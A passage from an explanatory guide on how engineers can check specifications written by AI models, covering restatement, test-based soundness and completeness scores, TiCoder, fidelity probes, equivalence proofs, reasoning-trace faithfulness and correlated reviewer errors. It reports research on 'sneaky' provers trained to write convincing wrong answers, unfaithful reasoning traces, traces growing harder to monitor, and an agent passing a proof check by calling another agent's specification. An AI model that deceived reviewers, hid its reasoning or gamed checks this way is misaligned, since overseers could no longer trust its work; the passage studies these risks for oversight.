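If the specification contains formal logic, the engineer can ask a model to restate the logic in plain language. This should be a different model from the one that wrote the formula, and it should see only the formula and the definitions of its terms. A model that has also seen the original request may repeat what the person asked for, even if the formula requires something else.

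Suppose the formula for the phone number rule uses the standard "until" of temporal logic, which requires every job to close eventually. A faithful restatement would read, "The contractor can see the number for as long as the job is open. Every job closes eventually." The engineer would immediately question the second sentence. "The contractor can see the number until the job closes" is shorter and more natural, but it hides the faulty requirement that every job close.

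The instructions to the restating model should therefore favour completeness over style. The model should list each of the formula's requirements on a separate line, including anything that must eventually happen, and give a situation that would violate each requirement.

The team can partly check the restatement by having another model translate it back into logic without seeing the original formula. A solver, a program that can compare logical formulas, then searches for a situation in which the two formulas disagree. Here it might find a job that never closes. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both models may mistranslate "until" in the same way.

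A restatement of a formula is a second text, so it can differ from the formula without anybody noticing. Darlington's ordinary phrases avoided part of this problem because they belonged to the specification itself and each had an exact definition.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to produce output that is easier for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct.

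In each round, the verifier first trained on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds. The prover then trained in two roles. It was rewarded in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The next verifier had to learn to detect those incorrect solutions too.

The researchers then gave solutions to people with limited time. As the models trained, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had judged solutions during the game. A prover trained only for correct answers solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost in making solutions clearer a "legibility tax".

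People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. The method therefore produced a model that could write persuasive wrong answers, as well as one that wrote clear, correct ones. An engineer can't assume that an easy-to-follow specification is right, even if the developer trained the model for clarity.

More recent work has extended the method. In 2025 Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day published a general framework for prover-verifier games, including versions in which the verifier can question the prover, and tried it on a task that involved checking code. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one fixed model to solve the problem and trains a second to put the solution in a form that is easier to check. This made solutions more legible without reducing accuracy, which supports using a separate model to restate formulas. But the improvement in legibility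 was a qualitative judgement, and the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

It is unclear how far this carries over to specifications. Kirchner and colleagues could reward the prover because every problem had a known answer. There is no known answer to whether an active lease should block a deletion, so the same training might teach a model to write rules that only look right to a verifier.

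### What a readable version can hide

The form of a specification may not matter much to how well people judge it. People in the capture-the-flag experiment preferred indented English to formulas but judged no better with it. Similarly, a tidy table may make an engineer more confident without helping them find more faults.

However, readers of the English version in that experiment had the same rules and had to work out the consequences themselves. The refund table shows some of the consequences, and anyone can see an empty row. This is a good reason to expect tables to help readers find gaps, but it is not experimental evidence. It also doesn't apply to rows that contain the wrong result, which a reader can accept as easily as a wrong sentence.

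Parnas proposes making reviewers use the document, because saying "OK" is easier than finding a subtle error. The reviewer has to identify the error cases, then explain why there can be no others and why the behaviour in each case is the desired one. For the refund table, that means writing a reason next to each result, other than that the prose says so. A reviewer who tries to justify manual review for every flagged request may realise that staff will spend ten minutes investigating a refund of three dollars.

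Shortening a specification creates a different risk, because it can leave out cases that matter. Zhang and Xia told their model to merge two descriptions of the billing feature into a single page with only three acceptance criteria. The result is easy to discuss, but none of the scenarios they then list covers a customer who changes plan halfway through the month. Small omissions don't worry them because they expect to correct them later. That is sensible if someone will check again before the software sends bills, but much less so for a rule that permanently erases records.

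Complete detail makes a specification slower to read, as Kelly's 21 pages show. A practical compromise is to put a short version first and link every important phrase in it to a full definition. The engineer can then read the whole short version and open the definitions that could cause serious harm if wrong.

A colleague can test whether the short version is faithful by reading only that version, predicting the result in several cases, and comparing those predictions with the full specification. For example, they might expect from the refund table that the shop will pay a request for exactly the limit. If the full specification sends that request to manual review, the table needs another row.

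## Testing a specification before any code exists

An engineer can test a specification without knowing why the model wrote any of its rules. Before any code exists, the engineer can write down an input and a possible output, then check whether the specification allows that pair. If it allows an output that is clearly wrong, or forbids one that is clearly right, the specification has a fault.

### Soundness and completeness

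A specification is sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Lahiri recommends measuring both against test cases. The tester collects some inputs with their correct outputs, then alters the outputs to make wrong ones, and calculates two shares:

> soundness = correct outputs the specification accepts ÷ correct outputs tried
>
> completeness = altered outputs the specification rejects ÷ altered outputs tried

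A specification should score high on both soundness and completeness. One that allows every output scores 1 for soundness and 0 for completeness, and one that forbids every output scores the reverse. Lahiri treats soundness as pass or fail, so a specification fails if it rejects even one correct output. This strictness suits approval decisions, because every such rejection means that either the specification or the test is wrong.

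The rental platform's specification is unsound because its lease rule stops an owner from deleting a sold building, which should be allowed. It is also incomplete because its phone number rule lets a contractor who never closed a job look up the tenant's number months later, which should be forbidden.

A missing rule affects only completeness. The photo-sharing specification has no rule on who may see the photos, so it allows both the owner and a stranger to open a private photo. A tester who tries only correct behaviour will never notice that the rule is missing.

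### The common elements of two lists

Lahiri gives an example in which experts missed a fault of this kind. GPT-4 had written a specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification was in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and had two conditions:

- Every element of the result is in both lists.
- No element occurs twice in the result.

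Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", the best of three grades. One test uses the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. The correct output, [2, 3], meets both conditions, so the specification is sound on this test. The next step is to try wrong outputs.

| Altered output | What is wrong with it | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | 2 and 3 are missing | Accepts | Rejects |
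| [2] | 3 is missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 2] | 2 occurs twice and 3 is missing | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 2] | 1 is not in the second list and 3 is missing | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | 4 is not in the first list | Rejects | Rejects |

The original rejects three of the five altered outputs, so its completeness is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. It accepts the other two because its first condition requires every number in the result to be in both lists, but doesn't require every number in both lists to be in the result. The corrected version requires a number to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. It rejects all five and scores 1.

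This fault could do real damage because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the original specification, and a proof checker would confirm that it did.

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, first found the fault using an automatic version of this test, which also gave a score of 0.6. The test used different lists and up to five altered outputs for each input. It could handle 64 of 153 specifications. It failed on the rest partly because the tool misread some files and partly because the proof checker had difficulty with certain conditions. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the checker would have to check every number up to 96.

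Most scores matched the experts' labels, but two more "strong" specifications were too weak. One described a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so 1,000 would have been an acceptable answer for [1, 2, 3]. The other had the same one-way condition as the common elements specification.

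In a few other cases, a correct specification failed the soundness check because the test was wrong. Someone copying the tests had written the cube of 5 as 25. An engineer should therefore check a failed test before changing the specification.

### Choosing the altered outputs

The score of 0.6 depends on which wrong outputs the tester tried. The original specification would have scored 0 on [], [2] and [3], but 1 on [7], [2, 2] and [1, 2]. The score is useful for comparing specifications on the same wrong outputs, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a specification passes. An engineer learns more from the wrong outputs that the specification accepted, since each is a specific failure that anyone can understand.

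Lahiri's 2024 tool made its alterations mechanically. It swapped true and false, changed whole numbers by up to 10, replaced or added a letter, and dropped or inserted list elements. Other researchers aim for more plausible mistakes. The method in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) tries random outputs first, then small changes to the correct output, because the wrong outputs that a specification accepts often resemble the correct one. In *SpecRL* (2026), a model proposes wrong outputs that target boundaries, off-by-one errors and unusual cases. For the online shop's refund rule, a request for exactly the limit would be a good case to test.

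Sometimes an altered output is still correct. If order doesn't matter, [3, 2] is also a correct answer for the common elements of the two lists, and a tester who counted it as wrong would unfairly penalize the specification for accepting it. The request to find the common elements doesn't specify whether order matters, so the engineer has to ask.

Testers can also alter a whole program and see whether the tests written from a specification then fail. If they still pass, either the tests are weak or the specification leaves that behaviour open. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written tests, attributes the miss to weak tests whenever the most natural interpretation of the specification would exclude the error, even if the specification doesn't state the expected behaviour. That may be fair when grading tests, but it is too lenient when deciding whether to approve the specification.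 For example, most models interpret "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number, but some users want every copy of a repeated number removed.

### Finding questions by comparing programs

The hard part is thinking of inputs that reveal a misunderstanding. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a system that finds them by having a model write several programs from the same description. If the programs give different outputs for some input, either the description has more than one interpretation or some of the programs are faulty. In both cases, a person can say which output is right.

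Suppose the description is "Find the shared elements from two lists."

1. The model writes several programs, here five, and several tests. Each test has an input and a proposed output.

2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.

3. It chooses the test that divides the programs most evenly. To measure this, it divides the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. For the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], two programs might return [2, 2] and three might return [2], which gives 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], all five return [2, 3]. That test scores 0, because the answer wouldn't distinguish between the programs.

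4. It shows the person the chosen test, which proposes that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The person answers yes, no or undefined. "Undefined" is for inputs that the function isn't meant to handle. In another version of TiCoder, the person types the correct output instead.

5. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer. If the person answers no, the two programs that return [2, 2] go. "Undefined" removes nothing.

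6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it runs out of useful tests or reaches a set number of questions. The person then gets the remaining programs and the tests they approved.

Someone approving a specification can use the same method, then discard all the programs and keep only the answer. Here, the answer becomes a new rule that no element occurs twice in the result.

### How well people answer

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). The participants were a mix of industry staff and PhD students, although Lahiri's later article calls them professional developers. Each person did three short tasks, using a different method for each. Each task came with four faulty programs written by a model and one correct program from the benchmark behind the task. The person had to identify the correct program or decide that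 there was none.

| Method | Correct evaluations | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds |
| First answered yes or no to two tests | 84% | 284 seconds |
| First supplied the outputs for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not. People also reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder.

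Part of the benefit probably came from having fewer programs to choose from. The researchers selected tests that each eliminated one or two wrong programs, so anyone who answered correctly had only three or four left. In real use, the model's tests may be less helpful. The faulty programs came from GPT-3.5, which made different mistakes from current models.

One task shows how people can make mistakes. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, but it is easy to overlook the start of the list and answer 3. Everyone who saw the test with the output 0 agreed that it was right, but half of those who had to supply the output answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. In another task, however, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who saw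 them answered no.

If a person answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program, so the researchers consider it essential that people can skip a question. An engineer answering questions about a specification should also be able to reply "I don't know" and pass the question to an owner or a lawyer.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaced single examples with multiple-choice questions about general behaviour. For instance, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one row per user and date, or every original row? The paper's tool, Socrates, looks for a situation in which many candidate programs behave differently and sorts the programs into at most four groups. A model then describes each group's behaviour in plain language.

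In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to supply the output for a given input. Some of those inputs were large tables or crowded photographs, so the gap may be smaller for simpler inputs.

Socrates also found the intended program in all 157 of its automated tests, but the simulated user never made a mistake and the intended program was always among the candidates. Neither is guaranteed for a real specification. If none of the model's options transfers a sold property to its buyer, the person can't select that behavior, so they need a "none of these" option and space to explain.

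### Checking for ambiguity without running programs

Engineers can't rely on the model to raise these questions itself. According to *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents ask for clarification, agents given ambiguous terms in a single exchange most often fail by picking a likely meaning and writing the code. An agent told to "clean up" some data may assume this means deleting every row with a missing value. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) recommends generating several solutions, or comparing several models, and treating large differences in behaviour as a warning that the requirements need clarifying.

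The same idea works with formulas. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times. A solver searched for situations where the translations disagreed. One pair of requirements set limits for detecting air in the blood line at flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min". Both ranges include 200, so the requirements don't determine which limit applies at that rate.

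After a round of clarification, the five translations agreed for all 64 requirements, which shows that the model now interprets each requirement consistently. A clinician still needs to judge whether the limit at 200 is safe for the patient, because the agreement doesn't establish that.

### Asking the specification questions

Prose specifications are harder to test because nobody can calculate whether a paragraph allows a given output. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) presents a method that tests them with questions. It is for old software that a team wants to rebuild. A model writes a specification of what the old program does, and the researchers then check whether the specification is accurate.

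Each probe consists of a question about the program's behaviour and an answer taken from the code. A model that sees only the specification answers the same question, and another model call compares the two answers. There are three possible results:

- **Agreement:** The answers match.
- **Contradiction:** The specification gives a different answer. For example, the code might give a 15% discount on an order of exactly 1,000 where the specification gives 20%.
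- **Gap:** The specification doesn't contain a clear answer. It might not mention that premium customers get a larger discount.

The fidelity score is the number of agreements divided by the number of probes. A model then revises the specification to deal with the contradictions and gaps, and new probes test the revised version.

Erata and colleagues tried this on 15 programs from a public credit card application. They kept 911 questions hidden from the model that made the revisions.

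| | Before | After seven revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Contradictions | 120 | 46 |
| Gaps | 256 | 59 |

Most of the improvement came from the first revision. Later revisions brought smaller gains, partly because each also made some correct answers wrong. The last one fixed 21 answers and made 21 correct ones wrong. An expert checked 30 of the edits against the code and found that five had introduced false claims. So an engineer who has a model correct a specification should rerun the old tests as well as the new one.

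The scores are approximate. The expert agreed with the models' verdict on 93 of 120 probes for the first version and 109 of 120 for the last. The comparison was also lenient, since a general statement that the program checks a limit could count as matching an exact limit. For the photo-sharing specification, that might hide the difference between a 10 MB limit and a 25 MB limit.

The researchers also compared a specification for a much larger commercial system with a more abstract document derived from it. Fidelity fell from 0.86 to 0.43, mainly because the abstract document left out details. Some of those details may not have mattered, but a team that approves only the abstract version should know how much is missing.

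Fidelity probes need existing code, and they treat that code as correct. If the old program charges customers twice in leap years, a specification that includes this fault gets a better score than one that omits it. For a new feature, the answers have to come from people. The engineer can collect questions and answers from them before they see the draft specification, then give a model only the specification and the questions. The model should quote the passage that supports each answer and reply "not stated" instead of guessing. Erata and colleagues didn't test this variation, but it might produce the following results on the rental platform.

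| Question | People's answer | Answer from the specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner has sold a building with tenants in it. Can the owner delete it now? | Yes | No, it has active leases | Contradiction |
| Can a new tenant see the previous tenant's repair history? | No | Not stated | Gap |
| Does the system record who deleted a property? | Yes | Yes | Agreement |

The engineer needs no knowledge of the model's reasoning to see that the first two need attention.

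### Comparing two specifications

Independent derivation gives the engineer a second specification to compare with the first. If both are written in formal logic, a computer can sometimes prove that they are equivalent, meaning they allow exactly the same behaviour. This takes two proofs, one that the second specification allows everything the first does, and one of the reverse.

In the common-elements example, every result the corrected specification allows also meets the original conditions, so the first proof succeeds. The reverse proof fails because the original specification allows an empty result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and the corrected one doesn't. This counterexample shows where the specifications differ.

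*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared specifications written by people and by AI. Experts wrote formal specifications for 164 small programming problems, and six models wrote their own. The researchers first filtered the specifications with tests. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted every correct output, and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. For 29 problems, both a human-written and an AI-written specification passed.

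| Result for the 29 pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 9 |
| Proved in one direction only | 3 |
| Proved in neither direction | 17 |

The failure to prove 20 of the pairs equivalent does not show that they differed. Yang and colleagues examined the three pairs with one proof by hand and found that all three were equivalent. The model had failed to find the other proof. The remaining 17 pairs may include both equivalent and different specifications. The models dated from late 2025 or earlier, and current models are far better at formal proofs, so repeating the experiment would probably settle more of them.

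An engineer should distinguish a failed proof, which leaves the question open, from a counterexample, which shows a real difference that somebody has to resolve.

### When two specifications agree and are both wrong

A proof that two specifications are equivalent does not show that either is correct. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a shared mistake. The task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is no such position. A model wrote 30 formal specifications. Eight were equivalent to one another and wrong, because they allowed −1 even when such a position existed. Only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong version.

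Dai and colleagues try to prevent this by making the model write the specification in two specially constructed languages. Both can express the right answer, but their building blocks differ so much that the model can't simply reuse the structure of its first attempt. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. (The paper uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round, so anyone comparing its results with Lahiri's should check the definitions.)

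The method worked better than voting, but not well enough to replace a person. On the stricter of two measures, between 44% and 69% of the accepted specifications were correct, depending on the model and the set of problems. For most problems, the method accepted no specification. When both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way in 22% of cases on one set of problems, compared with 25% when the model used a single language. On the other set, the figures were 6% and 10%. The models were small, and stronger models may do better.

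Agreement also means little if one author has copied from the other. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one AI agent writes a formal specification of eligibility rules, and a second is supposed to implement the rules independently in a program. The second agent can pass the proof check by having its program call the first agent's specification, so the researchers search for such calls and exclude any cases that contain them. They also alter the eligibility conditions to test whether the agreed specification is precise enough to detect the changes.

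Disagreement between specifications can reveal a gap in the description they came from. One of Dai and colleagues' problems was to decide whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word. The description didn't cover the case where the second word is empty. In one language, eight of the model's ten specifications required the answer "false" for this case. In the other, all ten required "true". The answer would have seemed clear from either language alone. Neither answer is a mistake, and only the person who wants the function can choose between them.

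### Questions that nobody asks

All these methods depend on a person or program raising the right question. TiCoder finds no question if every candidate program makes the same assumption. On the rental platform, every program might remove a tenant's access to their own lease when the owner deletes the property. Since the programs would all behave the same way, nobody would ask the tenant about it. An altered output can reveal this fault only if someone thinks to include the tenant's access in it.

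The people who write the tests should therefore include some whom the software will affect in different ways. For the deletion feature, the engineer could ask an owner, a tenant, a contractor and an auditor for three situations each. Before seeing the draft, each person should describe at least one outcome they would object to. These twelve situations will probably cover more than fifty from the model that wrote the specification would, because the model's tests are likely to share its assumptions.

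The answers may conflict. An owner might want all data about a sold building deleted, while the auditor needs its rent records for several years. Their tests require opposite results for the same deletion, so no specification can pass both. Someone with authority over the feature has to decide which test is right, or change the feature to hide the records from the owner but keep them available to the auditor.

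## How far to rely on explanations and critiques written by AI

Owners, tenants and auditors may take days to answer a question about a specification, but a model replies in seconds. An engineer who doubts the rental platform's lease rule can ask the model that wrote it for its reasons, or ask a second model what is wrong with it. Either reply will be fluent and may well be true, but the engineer should not rely on it without support from another source.

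### Whether the stated reason drove the choice

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what influenced the output. For example, a rationale that cites storage costs for a 10 MB photo limit is faithful only if those costs influenced the number. The model writes such a rationale after it has written the number, whereas a reasoning trace comes before the answer and can affect it.

Nobody can judge faithfulness from the wording alone, so researchers test it by experiment. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes a test in which the researcher changes the factors in the prompt that a trace presents as decisive, then checks whether the model's answer changes as the trace implies. An engineer can do a rough version of this by adding "storage costs nothing" to the original request and having the model write the specification again in a new session. Ten runs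 with the extra sentence and ten without would be enough for a first impression. If the limit is 10 MB in nearly all twenty, storage costs probably had little influence on it.

In another common test, researchers add a hint suggesting an answer to a question and look at the cases where the model switches to that answer. A faithful trace would mention the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in tests by Chen and colleagues (2025), reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young (2026), who evaluated 12 models with downloadable weights and found faithfulness rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness rate better than its size did.

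The range is so wide partly because the methods differ. Some studies check whether a trace acknowledges a hint, and their results depend on how that is judged (*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, 2026). Others alter the trace itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that cut traces short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them to see whether the answer changed. In one such experiment, summarised in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, corrupting a step stopped having any effect about 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. A reader who skips to the end for the conclusion may therefore be reading the part that least affected the answer.

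These experiments mostly used questions with known answers. A specification contains hundreds of small choices, and nobody has published a comparable rate for those.

Traces may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's trace harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

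### A good reason that played no part

When an engineer decides whether to approve a rule, the faithfulness of the model's rationale matters less than whether the rationale is true and justifies the rule. The engineer can check both without knowing anything about the model's computation. Suppose the rationale for a 10 MB file limit is storage costs. If the company's storage provider charges much more for files above that size, the limit is sensible even if the model copied it from other apps. If storage costs did drive the choice but the company switched last year to a provider without that charge, the rationale is faithful but the limit is pointless.

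Faithfulness matters more when the engineer wants to predict what the model has done elsewhere in the specification. If concern for tenants led to the lease rule, other rules probably protect tenants too. If the model only reproduced a rule that is common in property software, the engineer can't infer anything about the rest of the document. Faithfulness also matters if the model might be pursuing something other than the stated need, such as a specification that makes tests easy to pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring reasoning traces for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that this misses some of it and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

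A trace can be useful even when it is a poor record of the computation. For example, the remark "unclear whether moderators can delete photos, assume not" might raise a question for the people who want the software, whether or not it influenced the rule. But the engineer may never see such a remark. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of traces, and a summary can easily leave out a passing doubt.

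### Whether a person can follow it

Legibility is how easily a person can follow an explanation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores it from 0 to 4 and separately scores coverage, which is whether the reasoning trace contains all the steps someone would need to reach the same output. "Phones take large photos, so the limit should be 10 MB" is legible, but its coverage is poor because it gives no reason to choose 10 rather than 25. A trace can also get a high legibility score even when its reasoning is wrong.

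Long traces are hard to follow. People who checked them for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found them repetitive and badly structured, and lost track of how the premises led to the conclusions when the model corrected itself or jumped to another idea. Several stopped judging the text on its own and searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The AI was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full trace is public.

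| Explanation | Rated helpful |
|---|---|
| R1's reasoning trace | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 72.4% |
| Argument for the answer only | 83.0% |

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so people felt they understood R1 best when they read an explanation that R1 hadn't produced. An engineer's feeling that a rationale is illuminating is therefore very weak evidence of where the rule came from.

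### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by examining the model's internal activity directly. At each piece of text, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn these into ordinary sentences, which Anthropic developed using two modified copies of the model:

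1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies for a closer match, so the description has to carry as much information about the activation as possible.

The researchers measure the match like this:

> share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

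A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", which the model later used as its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned the difference back into numbers and added it to the activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. This is much better evidence than a rationale because it shows that what the description reported affected the output.

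But the descriptions can be false. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The theme is usually right, and claims that recur across several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and confirm them by other methods.

Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, and that turning internal activity into text was proving tractable but was not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

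Few engineers who approve specifications could use these methods, because commercial coding tools don't give customers access to the model's activations. Even a perfect translation of those activations would only explain why the model wrote 10 MB, and the company might still need 25 MB.

### Whether explanations help people spot wrong answers

Palod and colleagues tested how explanations affect people who can't easily check an answer themselves. They gave secondary school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, four of them right and four wrong. Participants earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

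| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer only | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more right answers when they saw the trace, but accepted wrong ones equally often with and without it. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces increase acceptance regardless of whether an answer is right. The one-sided argument did increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People were best at identifying wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

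The effect depended on how well people knew the problem. Those who said they knew the solution did best with the answer alone, judging 80.0% of cases correctly. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time judged 47.4% correctly with the answer alone and 64.0% with arguments on both sides. Engineers are often in the second group's position because they know enough to work out a clause but don't have time to do it.

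When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly in 55.8% of cases. When they found the trace unhelpful, they mostly rejected the answer and judged it correctly in 66.7% of cases. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. An engineer who can't follow a trace should therefore check the clause more closely rather than assume that the subject is too difficult for them.

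The wider literature offers little evidence that explanations prevent overreliance. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which explanations alone failed to reduce it and sometimes made it worse. Explanations helped when people had to engage with them, had something to gain, or found checking the explanation easier than doing the task. An explanation of a specification can meet the last condition. Checking that two quoted rules contradict each other is easier than finding the contradiction among 80 rules, but checking that a rule "follows industry practice" is no easier than researching the practice.

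Kim and colleagues (2025, cited by Palod and colleagues) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. So if a model writes that the law requires the company to erase tenants' records after six years, the engineer should ask the model for the specific provision and have the lawyer read it.

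### Why two models can miss the same fault

A second model seems to solve the problem of trusting the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the misses are related, the share is larger. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, it is:

> share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the miss rate and r is the correlation between the misses. With m = 0.2 and r = 0.25, the share of faults that both reviewers miss is 0.04 + 0.04 = 8%, twice what it would be if their misses were independent. If r were 1, the second reviewer would catch no faults that the first had missed.

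A correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that figure for 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged whether fixed claims were true. The correlation may be higher when one model judges what another has written. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to judge the claims from each model's internal activity. Using two classifiers instead of two models reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the classifiers were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28.

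Choosing the second model from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when their designs and providers differed.

A model that critiques a specification is likely to share errors with the model that wrote it, for three reasons. Models learn from much of the same text, so if most property software refuses to delete a building with active leases, they will all treat that rule as normal. The critic also reads the same document, and a section on deletion is more likely to prompt comments about deletion than the suggestion that owners need a way to transfer a building to its buyer. And both models' only information about what owners want is the one-sentence statement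 of need.

### Planted bugs that looked correct

Zietsman (2026) tested how well AI models review code without a specification of what it should do. Each experiment used five short functions with one planted bug apiece, and a model reviewed every function five times.

In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found all of them every time. In the second, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. At first, comments in the code stated the conventions, so Zietsman replaced them with neutral descriptions. Claude then found three of the bugs in every run and one in four runs out of five. It never found the last, which was in a function that estimated interest rates with a method bond traders don't use. In all five reviews, Claude raised a minor concern about sorting and declared the code correct.

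The third experiment added models from other companies. The table shows in how many of the five runs each one found the bug.

| Planted bug | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| External cause of an injury allowed as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
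| Wrong order of weights in a ship number's check digit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Gemini's success with the fuel reserve function is a good reason to use more than one provider. Claude's five reviews of that function were worse than no review, because they all presented the swapped values as the official rule. But no combination of these four models would have found the diagnosis bug.

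Zietsman's prewritten test scenarios caught every bug, but the comparison was unfair because their author knew where the bugs were. The results cover too few functions to estimate failure rates, so they serve only as illustrations. Two of the four reviewers were also built on Anthropic models, and newer models may know more of these conventions.

The experiments still apply to specifications, but Zietsman's remedy of giving the reviewer a specification does not. Zietsman points out that the hardest bugs would be those that break an unpublished internal policy, because no amount of training data could reveal them. A company's policy on sold buildings with tenants is likely to be unpublished.

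### How many known bugs review agents find

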